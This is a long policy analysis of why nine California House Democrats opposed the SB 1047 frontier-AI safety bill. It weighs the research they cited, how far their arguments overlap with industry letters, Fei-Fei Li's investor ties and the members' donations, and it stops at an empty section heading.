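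Whether the severe risks were "hypothetical" depends on what counts as evidence. No AI system had caused mass casualties by August 2024, and the bill's supporters did not claim that one had. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues were mainly concerned about future systems. On the day Lofgren wrote to Wiener, their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill because of severe risks from "the next generation of AI".

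Wiener did offer evidence that the danger was growing. He cited reports that national security experts had found AI models rapidly approaching dangerous capability with biological weapons, and he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified such weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Gandhi cited a study in which researchers turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary website-hacking abilities. He also claimed that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons", which suggests real attempts to obtain them, but the letter does not describe any. The members could reasonably ask for stronger proof, while supporters could reply that a law against mass-casualty attacks is of little use if it can pass only after one has happened.

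### The research the members cited

Lofgren supported her claim of "little scientific evidence" with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper by Kapoor and colleagues that mainly proposes a way to assess risk. They argue that researchers should measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with the internet, other software or closed models. Their steps for doing this include identifying the threat, the risk that exists without the model and the defenses already in place. They applied these steps to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that current research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk.

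The paper therefore supports Lofgren's narrow statement that evidence was scarce. It does not support the inference that the danger was small, because studies that fail to measure a risk leave its size unknown. The paper was also about open models, while she wrote of "advanced models" in general, and Kapoor and colleagues could not have tested the more powerful systems that SB 1047 was meant to cover. The bill itself used a version of their test. As supporters pointed out in their summary, it excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere, which limited a developer's responsibility to the danger that the model added.

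Lofgren and Eshoo used research more boldly in a footnote to the Rivas letter, which described "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" as "debunked" by Schaeffer and colleagues.

Researchers call an ability emergent when it seems to be missing in smaller models and then appears suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the models. If a task requires ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is p^10. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99 in larger models, the success rate goes from about 11 percent to 35 percent to 90 percent. The score jumps if researchers count only perfect answers, but it rises steadily if they give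 credit for each step.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models and found that the apparent jumps smoothed out under measures that gave partial credit. They also found that claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of published results clustered under a few scoring methods, and they produced similar jumps in image models by choosing the scoring rule. This is strong evidence against many claims of sudden change. But they did not show that the abilities were unreal, and they cautioned that they were not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

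The footnote also conflated two lines of work. The phrase "sparks of artificial general intelligence" comes from a Microsoft study of what GPT-4 could do across many tasks. The Schaeffer paper examined how abilities change with scale and did not test that study's findings. The paper was a fair example of the disagreement among researchers that the footnote was meant to illustrate, but "debunked" was an overstatement.

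The finding also does little to weaken the case for SB 1047. If abilities improve smoothly, developers can forecast them more easily, which makes a duty to test before release more practical. The danger can still increase suddenly, because someone trying to make a weapon has to get every essential step right, which makes the all-or-nothing score the relevant one.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has weakened Lofgren's claim more for cyberattacks than for biology. In a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, AI assistance had no significant effect on the main measure of novices' performance in biology work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later models or for trained scientists. Developers have raised their own assessments of the risk. Anthropic, in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, judged that Mythos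 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own framework. These are the companies' judgements of what their models could do, and neither document records an attack with mass casualties. California's legislative staff had come to treat the danger as real by July 2025, when *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill by Wiener, referred to "serious catastrophic risks" from the most powerful models. Lofgren's sentence was a defensible summary of the published research in August 2024, but it would need considerable qualification to describe cyber risk today.

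### Companies leaving California

Lofgren warned of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Nobody can test this forecast because Newsom vetoed the bill.

Wiener and Gandhi gave a good answer on incorporation when they both wrote that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. The bill's text is consistent with this but does not state it. It defined a developer as a person who trained a covered model and did not mention where that person was based or did business. Their test presumably came from the general limits on a state's power over outsiders. Either way, a company would have gained little by reincorporating in another state.

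Withholding a model was a more plausible response than leaving California. Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe. Meta did not have to leave Europe to do that. Wiener wrote that the only way to avoid the bill was to do no business in California. If so, a company could not escape its duties by withholding a single model, though courts might have taken a narrower view of the state's reach over a product never offered there. A decision not to release a model could also have been an intended result of the bill, which prohibited releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

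The two sides also disagreed about how many companies were likely to leave California. Wiener recalled that opponents had made similar predictions about the state's data privacy law and that these had proved false. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies, who thought Silicon Valley would not go away because of "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". The privacy law is an imperfect comparison because SB 1047 could block a product's release, and Saxenian assumed that the burden would be small, which the members disputed. Neither Lofgren nor her critics estimated how many companies would leave or withhold a model.

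### Physical materials as the alternative

Lofgren and Eshoo repeated the joint letter's call for federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and predicted that SB 1047 would have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Roll Call quoted a similar claim from the letter to Newsom, that the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

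Wiener did not address this argument in his reply of 11 August because Lofgren had not made it in her first letter. Gandhi did not answer it in his reply either. It deserved an answer because its central point is sound. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon from instructions alone, and controls on materials work no matter which AI model a person used, or whether they used one at all.

However, the proposal did not address much of what SB 1047 covered, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and severe harm from a model acting with little human supervision. An attacker can carry out a cyberattack with an ordinary computer, so controls on laboratory equipment or nuclear material would not help. Even for weapons, a government can both control the materials and require developers to test their models. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that robust controls already existed for "many" of the physical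 threats, which implies that some lacked them.

They supported their prediction by arguing that Californians could still download models released in other states. This was true of models from developers beyond California's legal reach, but according to Wiener, a developer that did business in California would have to comply wherever it released the model. Lofgren and Eshoo also described the bill as "restricting the open-sourcing" of such models. The enrolled text prohibited developers from making a model available, whether open or closed, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

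Releases from other states are a reason to prefer a national law to a state one, but not a reason for that law to regulate materials instead of models. A federal safety standard for AI developers would also apply in all fifty states.

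## Whose arguments the members used

Within days of the joint letter, critics linked the members' arguments to the technology industry. The San Francisco Chronicle, in the report that GovTech republished, wrote that the arguments "appear to echo" the concerns of open-weight model makers such as Meta and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. Gandhi told the nine members that their "arguments and inaccuracies" clearly echoed industry talking points, but left open whether this was deliberate.

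Neither the Chronicle nor Gandhi quoted an industry document to show the resemblance, but opponents had published enough letters and articles by mid-August to allow a direct comparison. The comparison supports part of the charge, because industry had already made several of the members' arguments. Others came from academics or federal agencies, and the two most detailed industry letters contain nothing like the members' proposal to control the physical tools for making weapons.

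### What opponents had already published

The broad case against the bill was public by June. In a coalition letter that the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published, the signers warned that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". They also objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. In July, Fortune (2024) reported critics' warnings that the bill would concentrate power in a few rich companies, hurt startups and open-source developers, and let China take the lead.

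Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, made a much more detailed case. In *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) described Casado, one of the firm's partners, as a "particularly forceful voice" among the investors who opposed the bill. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, five days before Lofgren did. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disclosed to Wiener that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI.

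Ramaswamy argued that the bill would reach startups, because many already spent more than $100 million on training and the computing thresholds would soon cover many more models. He thought company officers who had to certify risks under penalty of perjury could face prosecution over judgement calls. He read the shutdown requirement as applying to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not", and added that hackers could exploit a kill switch. He also argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce, put open-weight models at a disadvantage and came at the worst time, since Chinese companies were catching up.

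Engine, a nonprofit that represents startups in policy debates, wrote to Wiener on 6 August. Engine (2024) called certifying a model's safety before anyone had trained or tested it "guesswork at best", and wanted the law to target harmful uses and users instead of developers. It said open-source AI matters to startups because it saves them the most expensive parts of building a model. Engine also warned of "regulatory moats" around the big developers and a "patchwork" of state rules. It liked CalCompute but wanted the Legislature to pursue it through a different bill.

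Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, published her op-ed in *Fortune* on the same day. Li (2024) called the bill well-meaning but warned of significant unintended consequences. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted her main points. Li thought developers could not predict every use of their models and would pull back if the law punished them for failing to do so. She also argued that people would hesitate to build on programs that someone might later delete, and that students would lose access to open-weight models. She called the restrictions on open development a "death knell" for academic AI. She ended by supporting AI legislation in principle and offering to work with Wiener on it (reprinted in Fortune China, 2024).

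Other objections came from outside business. CalChamber reported a statement from academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford, who criticized "the unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and feared that developers would release fewer open-weight models. On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI, a research group, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The three organizations supported the goal of responsible AI development but asked for changes to protect the open-source community. Lofgren had sent her first letter a day earlier, so she could not have taken her arguments from theirs, but the members who signed the joint letter could have read it.

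### Where the arguments overlap

In the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, the July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Google Research blog post on a 2017 discovery, and a Verge article about Meta. In the Rivas letter, Lofgren and Eshoo cited academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports, Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness, and a *Nature* article on big technology companies' control of AI in health care. They did not name an investor, a startup group or a business chamber as the source of any argument in their letters.

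The table compares those citations with texts opponents had already published. Someone may have made any of these arguments earlier, in a meeting or on social media.

| Argument | Opponents who had already made it | Members who made it | Source named in Lofgren's first letter or the Rivas letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill will discourage releases of open-weight models, which small firms rely on | Critics in Fortune, July, on harm to open source; Engine and Li, 6 August, on liability | Lofgren; Lofgren and Eshoo | NTIA's report; Mozilla's 2023 statement |
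| Methods for testing AI safety are immature | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Lofgren; the joint letter's signers; Lofgren and Eshoo | None on testing methods; two papers on disagreement among researchers |
| Nobody will build on a model that someone else can switch off | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August, on sudden loss of access; Li, 6 August, on reluctance to build | Lofgren | None |
| Companies will leave California or withhold models | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Lofgren; the joint letter's signers | The Verge, on Meta in Europe |
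| The United States could lose its lead in AI | June coalition letter; critics in Fortune, July, on China | Lofgren; Lofgren and Eshoo, on China | None on China |
| The bill will strengthen the largest companies | Critics in Fortune, July | Lofgren and Eshoo | *Nature* |
| AI needs national rules | Engine, 6 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | None |
| The bill neglects present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes | Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Engine | Lofgren; the joint letter's signers; Lofgren and Eshoo | Kapoor and colleagues, on the lack of evidence for severe harm; Reuters, on present misuse |
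| Federal rules should control the physical tools for making weapons | Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Engine | The joint letter's signers; Lofgren and Eshoo | The joint letter itself |

The closest match concerns Europe. Ramaswamy wrote that it was not a "far-fetched possibility" that developers would leave California or cut the state off, and pointed out that Meta and Apple were withholding AI products in the European Union. Five days later, Lofgren wrote that the same risk was "not entirely speculative" and gave Meta, but not Apple, as her example. Both cited the same Verge article of 18 July. The resemblance is close enough that it is reasonable to suspect Lofgren borrowed from Ramaswamy or both had seen the same briefing. But Meta's decision was the obvious recent example, and anyone looking for one that week might have found that article.

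On the shutdown requirement, Lofgren's reasoning was closer to Li's than to Ramaswamy's. Ramaswamy relied on the bill's definition of a full shutdown and on the danger from hackers, and Lofgren used neither argument. Like Li, she worried about people who build on someone else's model. Li published her op-ed only a day before Lofgren sent her letter, so Lofgren had little time to borrow from it, though enough to add a sentence or two. An analyst made a similar point in GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”*, saying that the bill seemed to assume developers could control derivative models.

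Li and Lofgren also described liability in similar terms. Li claimed that the bill held liable "the party responsible and the original developer", according to an open letter to her from Marcus, a cognitive scientist who disputed her reading of the bill. Lofgren wrote that it would hold "the original developer" liable for misuse downstream. The next step in the argument was that big companies would stop making open-source models and smaller startups would suffer. According to GovTech, Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and many others in technology said this. Lofgren made the same argument, but by August it was the standard objection among people who worked with open models.

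Lofgren's most distinctive mistake, the claim that firms had to follow NIST's guidance, does not appear in the earlier industry letters. Ramaswamy had complained instead about a lack of standardized benchmarks, and Engine about certifying a model before testing it.

Lofgren also left out some of the industry's most prominent claims. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", as Brookings reported. Andreessen Horowitz had raised the threat of jail for perjury in a published interview with one of its partners, Anjney Midha, and devoted a section of its August letter to perjury. Lofgren didn't use the perjury argument, although the July text still contained the perjury clause when she wrote to Wiener. She also left out the firm's constitutional argument and its claim that the bill would soon apply to startups. If she worked from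 the Andreessen Horowitz letter at all, she used only some of its arguments.

Khanna's statement is harder to trace. His warning that the bill would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses resembles what Andreessen Horowitz and Engine had said, but it is so general that it could have come from many sources. His phrase "as currently written" doesn't help identify the source, because it is a stock phrase that the June coalition and Mozilla had both used.

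### Academic and federal sources

The members probably took their complaint about present harms more from academics than from investors. Ramaswamy did not ask for rules on any of the dangers Lofgren listed, and argued that existing criminal law already covered the severe harms in SB 1047. Wiener told Lofgren that some of the companies opposing his bill also opposed some or all of the other AI bills then before the Legislature, which included measures on discrimination and deepfakes.

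Some academics have long argued that attention to hypothetical catastrophes draws effort away from harms that AI already causes. Lofgren and Eshoo cited the linguist Emily Bender, who is associated with that view and had testified at a Science Committee hearing in October 2023. They told Rivas that her testimony "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". Wiener had not yet introduced the bill when she testified, so Lofgren and Eshoo applied her testimony to its provisions themselves. The date is relevant to where the members' arguments came from, because their committee heard Bender's testimony more than nine months before Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener.

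They also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, as evidence that researchers disagreed about the scope and definitions of AI safety. The paper fairly showed that the field was unsettled, but their selection of experts was one-sided. Bengio and colleagues published their letter supporting the bill on the day Lofgren wrote to Wiener, and Lofgren and Eshoo did not mention it when they described the disagreement to Rivas twelve days later. They had looked for experts who supported their position, which is common in political letters and differs from taking arguments from industry.

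On open-weight models, Lofgren relied mainly on NTIA, a federal agency that had sought public comment before advising against restrictions. She cited its report by name, so readers can check her source on this point.

Andreessen Horowitz, Engine and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all submitted comments to NTIA in March 2024, and the Chamber praised open-source AI in its comment. Lofgren may have agreed with these groups partly because she and they drew on the same federal inquiry. Submitting a comment does not prove that a group changed the agency's conclusion, since anyone could take part, including supporters of stricter rules.

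### Li's op-ed and her investors

Pelosi relied on Li more openly than on any industry group. In the copy of her statement on Longterm Wiki, she referred readers to "Stanford scholar Fei-Fei Li" in order "to create a better path", described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", and linked to the op-ed. Pelosi offered little analysis of her own, so much of her argument depended on Li's reputation.

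Li was also co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, an AI startup. Andreessen Horowitz and two other investment firms led its initial funding of $230 million, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Andreessen Horowitz's investment was already public when Li wrote her op-ed. Goldman (2024), citing Reuters, had reported it in *Fortune* in May 2024, three months before the magazine published the op-ed.

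After the veto, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement had both prominently cited Li's op-ed. He added that neither the members nor *Fortune* had mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her company. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, reprinted the passage.

The record supports Lovely's claim that Pelosi cited Li. Pelosi's statement introduces Li by her Stanford affiliation and reputation, without mentioning World Labs or its investors there. Lovely was right about the *Fortune* op-ed, because the short biography beside it called Li a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI" without naming her company. He would be wrong if he meant the whole magazine, given Goldman's article in May. By the time of the veto, Fortune (2024) also mentioned World Labs and its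 $230 million when describing Li's opposition to the bill.

Lovely's claim that the joint letter cited Li but left out her funding has less support. He must have meant the letter of 15 August, since neither Lofgren's first letter nor the Rivas letter mentions Li. But the Chronicle, which covered the joint letter when it came out, reported Li's opposition without connecting it to the letter, and Gandhi's long reply to the signers did not mention her. Of the three, only Lovely reports that the signers cited Li, and the claim about her funding also depends on his reading.

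Pelosi should have told readers that a leading opponent of the bill had funded Li's company, World Labs. She presented Li as an independent scholar, and readers would have wanted to know about the funding when deciding how much weight to give Li's opinion. The omission matters less for the joint letter, because the signers took much of their analysis from Lofgren's first letter, which did not rely on Li. It is unclear from these accounts whether any of the nine knew who had invested in World Labs.

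The investment also does not show that Andreessen Horowitz shaped the op-ed. Li had her own reasons to care about academic access to open-weight models, and researchers at nine universities and campuses signed a statement with similar concerns. She did use one of the investors' slogans when she wrote that the bill would harm "the public sector, academia, and 'little tech'". The Chronicle reported that venture capitalists such as Andreessen said they were advocating for "little tech". After the veto, Pelosi gave a list similar to Li's when she thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academia.

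### How opponents cited the members

Business groups quickly began citing Lofgren. Two days after her letter to Wiener, the L.A. Area Chamber applauded her and joined the opposition (L.A. Area Chamber, 2024). The chamber's chief executive, Maria Salinas, repeated Lofgren's sentence about voluntary guidance from industry and NIST with only small changes, including the mistaken claim that firms had to adhere to it. She also reproduced much of Lofgren's list of neglected harms. In this case, the business group clearly borrowed from the member of Congress.

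CalChamber, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, promoted Lofgren's letter the same week. It described the bill's opponents as "Tech Experts" and a "Leading Calif. Democrat", and quoted Lofgren alongside Li and the academic researchers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom on 22 August that it shared many of the concerns of Lofgren and Khanna, with a footnote for each.

The joint letter gave opponents a stronger authority to cite. Eight organizations asked Newsom for a veto in a letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. They said they agreed with the eight members of Congress and quoted the members' sentence about developers being unable to control what users do. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) dates the organizations' letter to 28 August and says it followed "growing opposition" from the California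 delegation and Pelosi.

Engine, one of the eight organizations, had told Wiener earlier in the month that liability belonged with the people who misuse AI. It now quoted members of Congress who had made a similar point. Newsom could have taken this as two groups reaching the same conclusion independently, even if the members had first heard the argument from startups and investors.

On 29 August, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) listed all eight signers and cited Pelosi, whom it mistakenly called the House minority leader. Its state policy director, Khara Boender, said the bill's goals appeared "well-intentioned, but poorly informed", almost the same words Pelosi had used two weeks before. These groups had their own reasons for opposing the bill, and several would have opposed it without help from Congress. The nine members gave them senior Democratic opposition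 to a Democratic senator's bill, which the groups could not supply themselves.

### Staff expertise and industry influence

Lofgren and Eshoo, in describing to Rivas where their views came from, credited the Science Committee's minority staff. They also said that their staff constantly discussed AI risks with academics, civil society groups, companies of all sizes, open-source developers, federal agencies and "venture capital". This does not rebut Gandhi's charge, since they confirmed that staff spoke to the kinds of people whose arguments he thought the members had repeated.

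Other evidence suggests that the staff did substantive work. The letters cite technical papers and the committee's own hearing, and they concede that parts of the bill were good. Lofgren's first letter and the Rivas letter list the same member of the minority staff as the contact for questions, which is consistent with one office developing the argument over several weeks. Staff expertise makes uncritical copying less likely, but it doesn't rule out industry influence, because expert staff can also take an argument from an investor, decide that it is sound and put it in a letter.

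The members repeated arguments industry had already made, but the word "echo" is misleading if it implies that industry was their only source. Gandhi also had an interest in using the word, because Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill and wanted readers to discount the members' opposition.

On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association gave the Assembly Appropriations Committee its view of SB 1047 in a sentence that shares 27 consecutive words with the June coalition letter (NVCA, 2024). A match that long can't be chance, so one group must have copied the other or both must have used the same template. Neither Lofgren's first letter nor the Rivas letter overlaps nearly as much with the letters from Andreessen Horowitz and Engine.

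Looser similarities are much weaker evidence. A match points to copying only if it would be unlikely otherwise, as with a long identical sentence or an unusual error in both texts. Lofgren and Ramaswamy may have cited the same Verge article because one read the other, because someone briefed them both, or because each searched for a recent example. People who read the same bill can also reach the same view separately. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that developers of open-source models could not track every change to their code or make sure an off switch worked. The bill was already before Newsom by then, so the earlier letters could have influenced him or he could have worked it out for himself, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

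Even if no text matched, the members could still have taken their arguments from lobbyists, because a lobbyist can explain an argument in a meeting and the staff can then write it in their own words.

Drafts of the letters would be the best evidence, especially those with comments or tracked changes that show who supplied a passage. Emails and meeting calendars from the first week of August could show whether anyone from Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator or Meta contacted Lofgren's staff before she wrote to Wiener. The minority staff's memo on the amendments might show which outside analyses the staff used, but it came after the first two letters. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so the members would have to release most of these records voluntarily.

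Lobbying disclosures would be less useful. Federal reports list the issues a client lobbied on and the chamber its lobbyists contacted, but not the individual member or what was discussed. The federal disclosure law also mainly covers federal legislation and policy, so a lobbyist might not have had to report a conversation with a House office about a state bill. California's reports can show who lobbied on SB 1047 in Sacramento, but would not normally show who briefed a congressional office in Washington.

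## Why they entered a state fight

Contact with industry may explain where the nine members got some of their arguments, but not why they opposed a bill they could not vote on. Korte and Gardiner (2024), in *Sacramento's AI fight goes national*, called Lofgren's first letter an "unusual step". The members cited Congress's role and California's economy as their reasons, while their critics pointed to campaign donors, family investments and Pelosi's rivalry with Wiener over her House seat.

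| Explanation | Members it fits | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Committee work and a belief in federal rules | Lofgren and Eshoo closely; the other six signers loosely; Pelosi poorly | Lofgren and Eshoo's own words |
| The local economy | Four members by district; all nine if "local" means California | The members' own words |
| Donors | Best documented for Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and Pelosi | Inference from contribution totals |
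| Family investments | Pelosi | Inference from her husband's holdings |
| Rivalry with Wiener | Pelosi | Inference from timing and later events |

Concern for California's economy is the only explanation that fits all nine Democrats. The eight who signed the joint letter warned of risks to the economy, and Pelosi said she wanted the state to lead in AI. But the same concern could have led California's 31 other House Democrats to join them, and it didn't, so it can't fully explain why these nine got involved.

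The last three explanations (donors, investments and rivalry) are based only on inference. None of the nine Democrats gave any of them as a reason, and Pelosi or her office rejected the two that apply only to her.

### Committee work and a belief in federal rules

This explanation fits Lofgren best, because she gave her committee's jurisdiction as her reason for writing to Wiener. Eshoo was the second-ranking Democrat on Energy and Commerce, according to ProPublica, and she and Lofgren argued in the Rivas letter that California should defer to the federal government.

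The congressional Democrats may have opposed the bill because they believed national rules would work better than state ones, or because they wanted to keep decisions about AI in their own committees. In August, Politico (2024) pointed out in its afternoon newsletter that California could effectively set standards for the whole country. Members of Congress with either motive had reason to object to that, and would probably have written much the same letter.

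Congress could have overridden SB 1047 with a later federal law, so a belief in federal rules doesn't by itself explain why members of Congress asked California to drop the bill. A California law might still have influenced Congress, since the state's politicians would have had an existing system to defend.

Congress also had little to offer in place of SB 1047. KQED reported after the veto that Lofgren's committee had approved nine bills in recent weeks, all with uncertain prospects in the House. No committee had passed anything with the scope and scale of SB 1047. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the state Assembly's privacy committee, had complained about Congress's inaction to Politico in August: "It's cute that they're coming out against legislation and failing to do anything." She agreed that federal action would be preferable if Congress could act, so she and Lofgren differed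 mainly over what a state should do in the meantime.

Committee work explains the other opponents' involvement less well. Members with similar posts, such as Ted Lieu, stayed out of the dispute. Pelosi had no committee seat, and she said on the radio that California had a responsibility of its own.

### The economy of their districts

Four of the nine had an obvious local interest. Pelosi represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Google's is in Mountain View, which was in Eshoo's district, and Nvidia's is in Santa Clara, which was in Khanna's. Lofgren's district was more mixed. It included part of San Jose, but Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office (2024) also listed communities in Monterey, San Benito and Santa Cruz counties.

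Members of Congress often defend large local employers, and they don't need a donation to do so. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, was a longtime ally of Wiener, yet KQED reported that she too had written an open letter about SB 1047, saying "more work needs to be done" with industry, government and community groups before legislating. Pelosi could likewise have reached that position without wanting to hurt Wiener.

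Local employers disagreed about the bill, however. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic had asked for amendments and shown it was willing to work with Wiener. Local voters may also have disagreed with local companies. In an opinion article for The Guardian after the veto, Lovely reported that 62 percent of Californians supported the bill in a September poll, which a polling group sympathetic to the bill had designed with one of the bill's opponents. The poll was statewide, so it can't show what people in these four districts thought. But if their constituents shared the statewide view, the four members' position on the bill was closer to that of companies in their districts than to that of their voters.

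The five signers from outside the Bay Area are harder to explain by the employers in their districts, which did not contain the headquarters of the largest AI developers. Kevin Mullin, whose district covered most of the peninsula between San Francisco and Palo Alto, did not sign, although a theory based on district employers would have made him a likelier signer than those five.

A senior colleague's request may be enough to explain why these five signed the joint letter. Lofgren had already supplied the analysis, and signing would have had very little downside for a member from San Diego or Anaheim. This is also an inference, but it requires fewer assumptions than attributing separate business or donor motives to each of the five.

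### Donors

A report that a politician received $1 million "from Google" is easy to misread because such totals usually combine donations from the company's political action committee (PAC) with donations from its employees and their families. Federal law bars a company from giving its own funds to a candidate for Congress, but it can run a PAC, which collects voluntary contributions, mostly from employees. The PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, or $10,000 over a two-year cycle with a primary and a general election. Employees can also give in their own names and must report who employs them.

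Lovely reported the largest figures in a Guardian article that Encode, the bill's co-sponsor, republished. By his count, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million from the industry, nearly half of the money from their top 20 lifetime contributors. Google gave the most, nearly $1 million. These totals cover whole careers, and Lofgren entered Congress in 1995, three years before Google existed, so much of the money probably came long before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI.

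The records of Google's PAC can be used to roughly divide the Google total. The PAC gave Lofgren $88,000 in 30 contributions, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from to Lofgren For Congress*. The table also includes figures from ProPublica's pages on Eshoo and Pelosi.

| Member | Contributions from Google's PAC | Most recent contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | $88,000 since October 2006 | October 2024 |
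| Eshoo | $80,500 since September 2006 | September 2022 |
| Pelosi | At least $57,500 since February 2012 | September 2022 |
| Khanna | None expected, since he says he refuses PAC money | Not applicable |

Google's PAC therefore gave Lofgren and Eshoo a combined $168,500. If Lovely's total covers the same campaign accounts, more than four-fifths of the Google money the three members received came from individuals.

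Rep. Ro Khanna created a No PAC Caucus in Congress because he wanted politicians who were not "indebted to the big corporations and special interests", according to his office's *Government Reform*. Legilist, a website that compiles election records, shows only $2,000 from PACs and parties in a campaign that raised more than $10 million. His money from the technology industry came almost entirely from individuals, and many of the people in his district who could afford large contributions worked in technology.

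An employee's political donation is poor evidence of what the employer wants. The Guardian article noted that more than 110 current and former staff of the five leading AI companies endorsed SB 1047, even though most of the industry opposed it. People also give to politicians for reasons unrelated to their work, such as abortion rights or keeping a Democratic majority.

The timing of the PAC's contributions to Lofgren doesn't suggest a reward either. It gave her $2,500 in February 2024, nine days after Wiener introduced the bill, and $2,500 in October, less than three weeks after the veto. Its 2024 total was $5,000, the same as in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The PAC's $10,000 for the 2023–24 cycle was the legal maximum, but about 0.4 percent of the $2.3 million that Legilist shows her campaign raising.

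The technology industry as a whole gave her more. Turning Point Action's *PAC Contributions* (2026), a conservative campaign group's sheet based on federal election data, puts her PAC money for the cycle at $618,100. Technology and computer PACs were her largest category, giving $82,000, or about 13 percent. The sheet lists $266,003 in PAC money for Pelosi, with 38 percent from labor unions and 18 percent from corporations. These figures exclude individual contributions, which can matter more to a politician like Pelosi who has wealthy supporters.

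The best reason to take the donor explanation seriously in Pelosi's case is her closeness to one such supporter, the venture capitalist Ron Conway. Politico (2024) reported in an October newsletter that the two had long been close and that Conway had lobbied hard against the bill. But Conway had also backed Wiener's campaigns, and technology workers had given Wiener money and votes for years. Wiener wrote SB 1047 anyway, so such support did not determine how a politician would act.

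Eshoo and Cárdenas do not fit this explanation well. Eshoo announced in November 2023 that she would leave Congress, and Fortune (2023) listed Cárdenas among other California Democrats who were retiring or seeking other offices. In August 2024, neither needed donors for another House campaign, and Google's PAC had last given to Eshoo almost two years before the joint letter. Retiring members can still care about future jobs, old friendships and their allies' campaigns, but these motives are much harder to test than a need for campaign money, and these contribution records don't support them.

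Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* was more certain, calling the members' motives "transparent". It noted that Google had donated heavily to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna and had lobbied hard against the bill, and said that Andreessen Horowitz appeared to have influence with Lofgren. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that a partner at the firm was the first to publish the joint letter. If so, someone with an early copy probably passed it on, which would be evidence of contact between the firm and the members' side, but not of payment.

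Donors may have influenced members less directly than by trading money for a letter. Long relationships give donors access, and a member who often hears from investors and executives may come to find their worries reasonable. Members who represent Silicon Valley or work on technology policy also hear from these people regardless of donations. Donations, district and committee work could all have inclined Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna toward the same position, so contribution totals can't show which of them mattered.

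Later spending is another reason not to infer a politician's views from a list of donors. In October 2024, Politico suggested that angry venture capitalists could put millions into a House race against Wiener. In the 2026 race, however, the political group Abundant Future spent about $2 million supporting him in the general election and about $1.8 million opposing his rival, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks such spending. Meta, OpenAI, Palantir and another company, or their executives, also gave him $24,600 directly, although Meta and OpenAI had fought his bill two years earlier. Citation Needed also lists $52,500 in support for Lofgren from Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and two other companies or their executives.

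### Family investments

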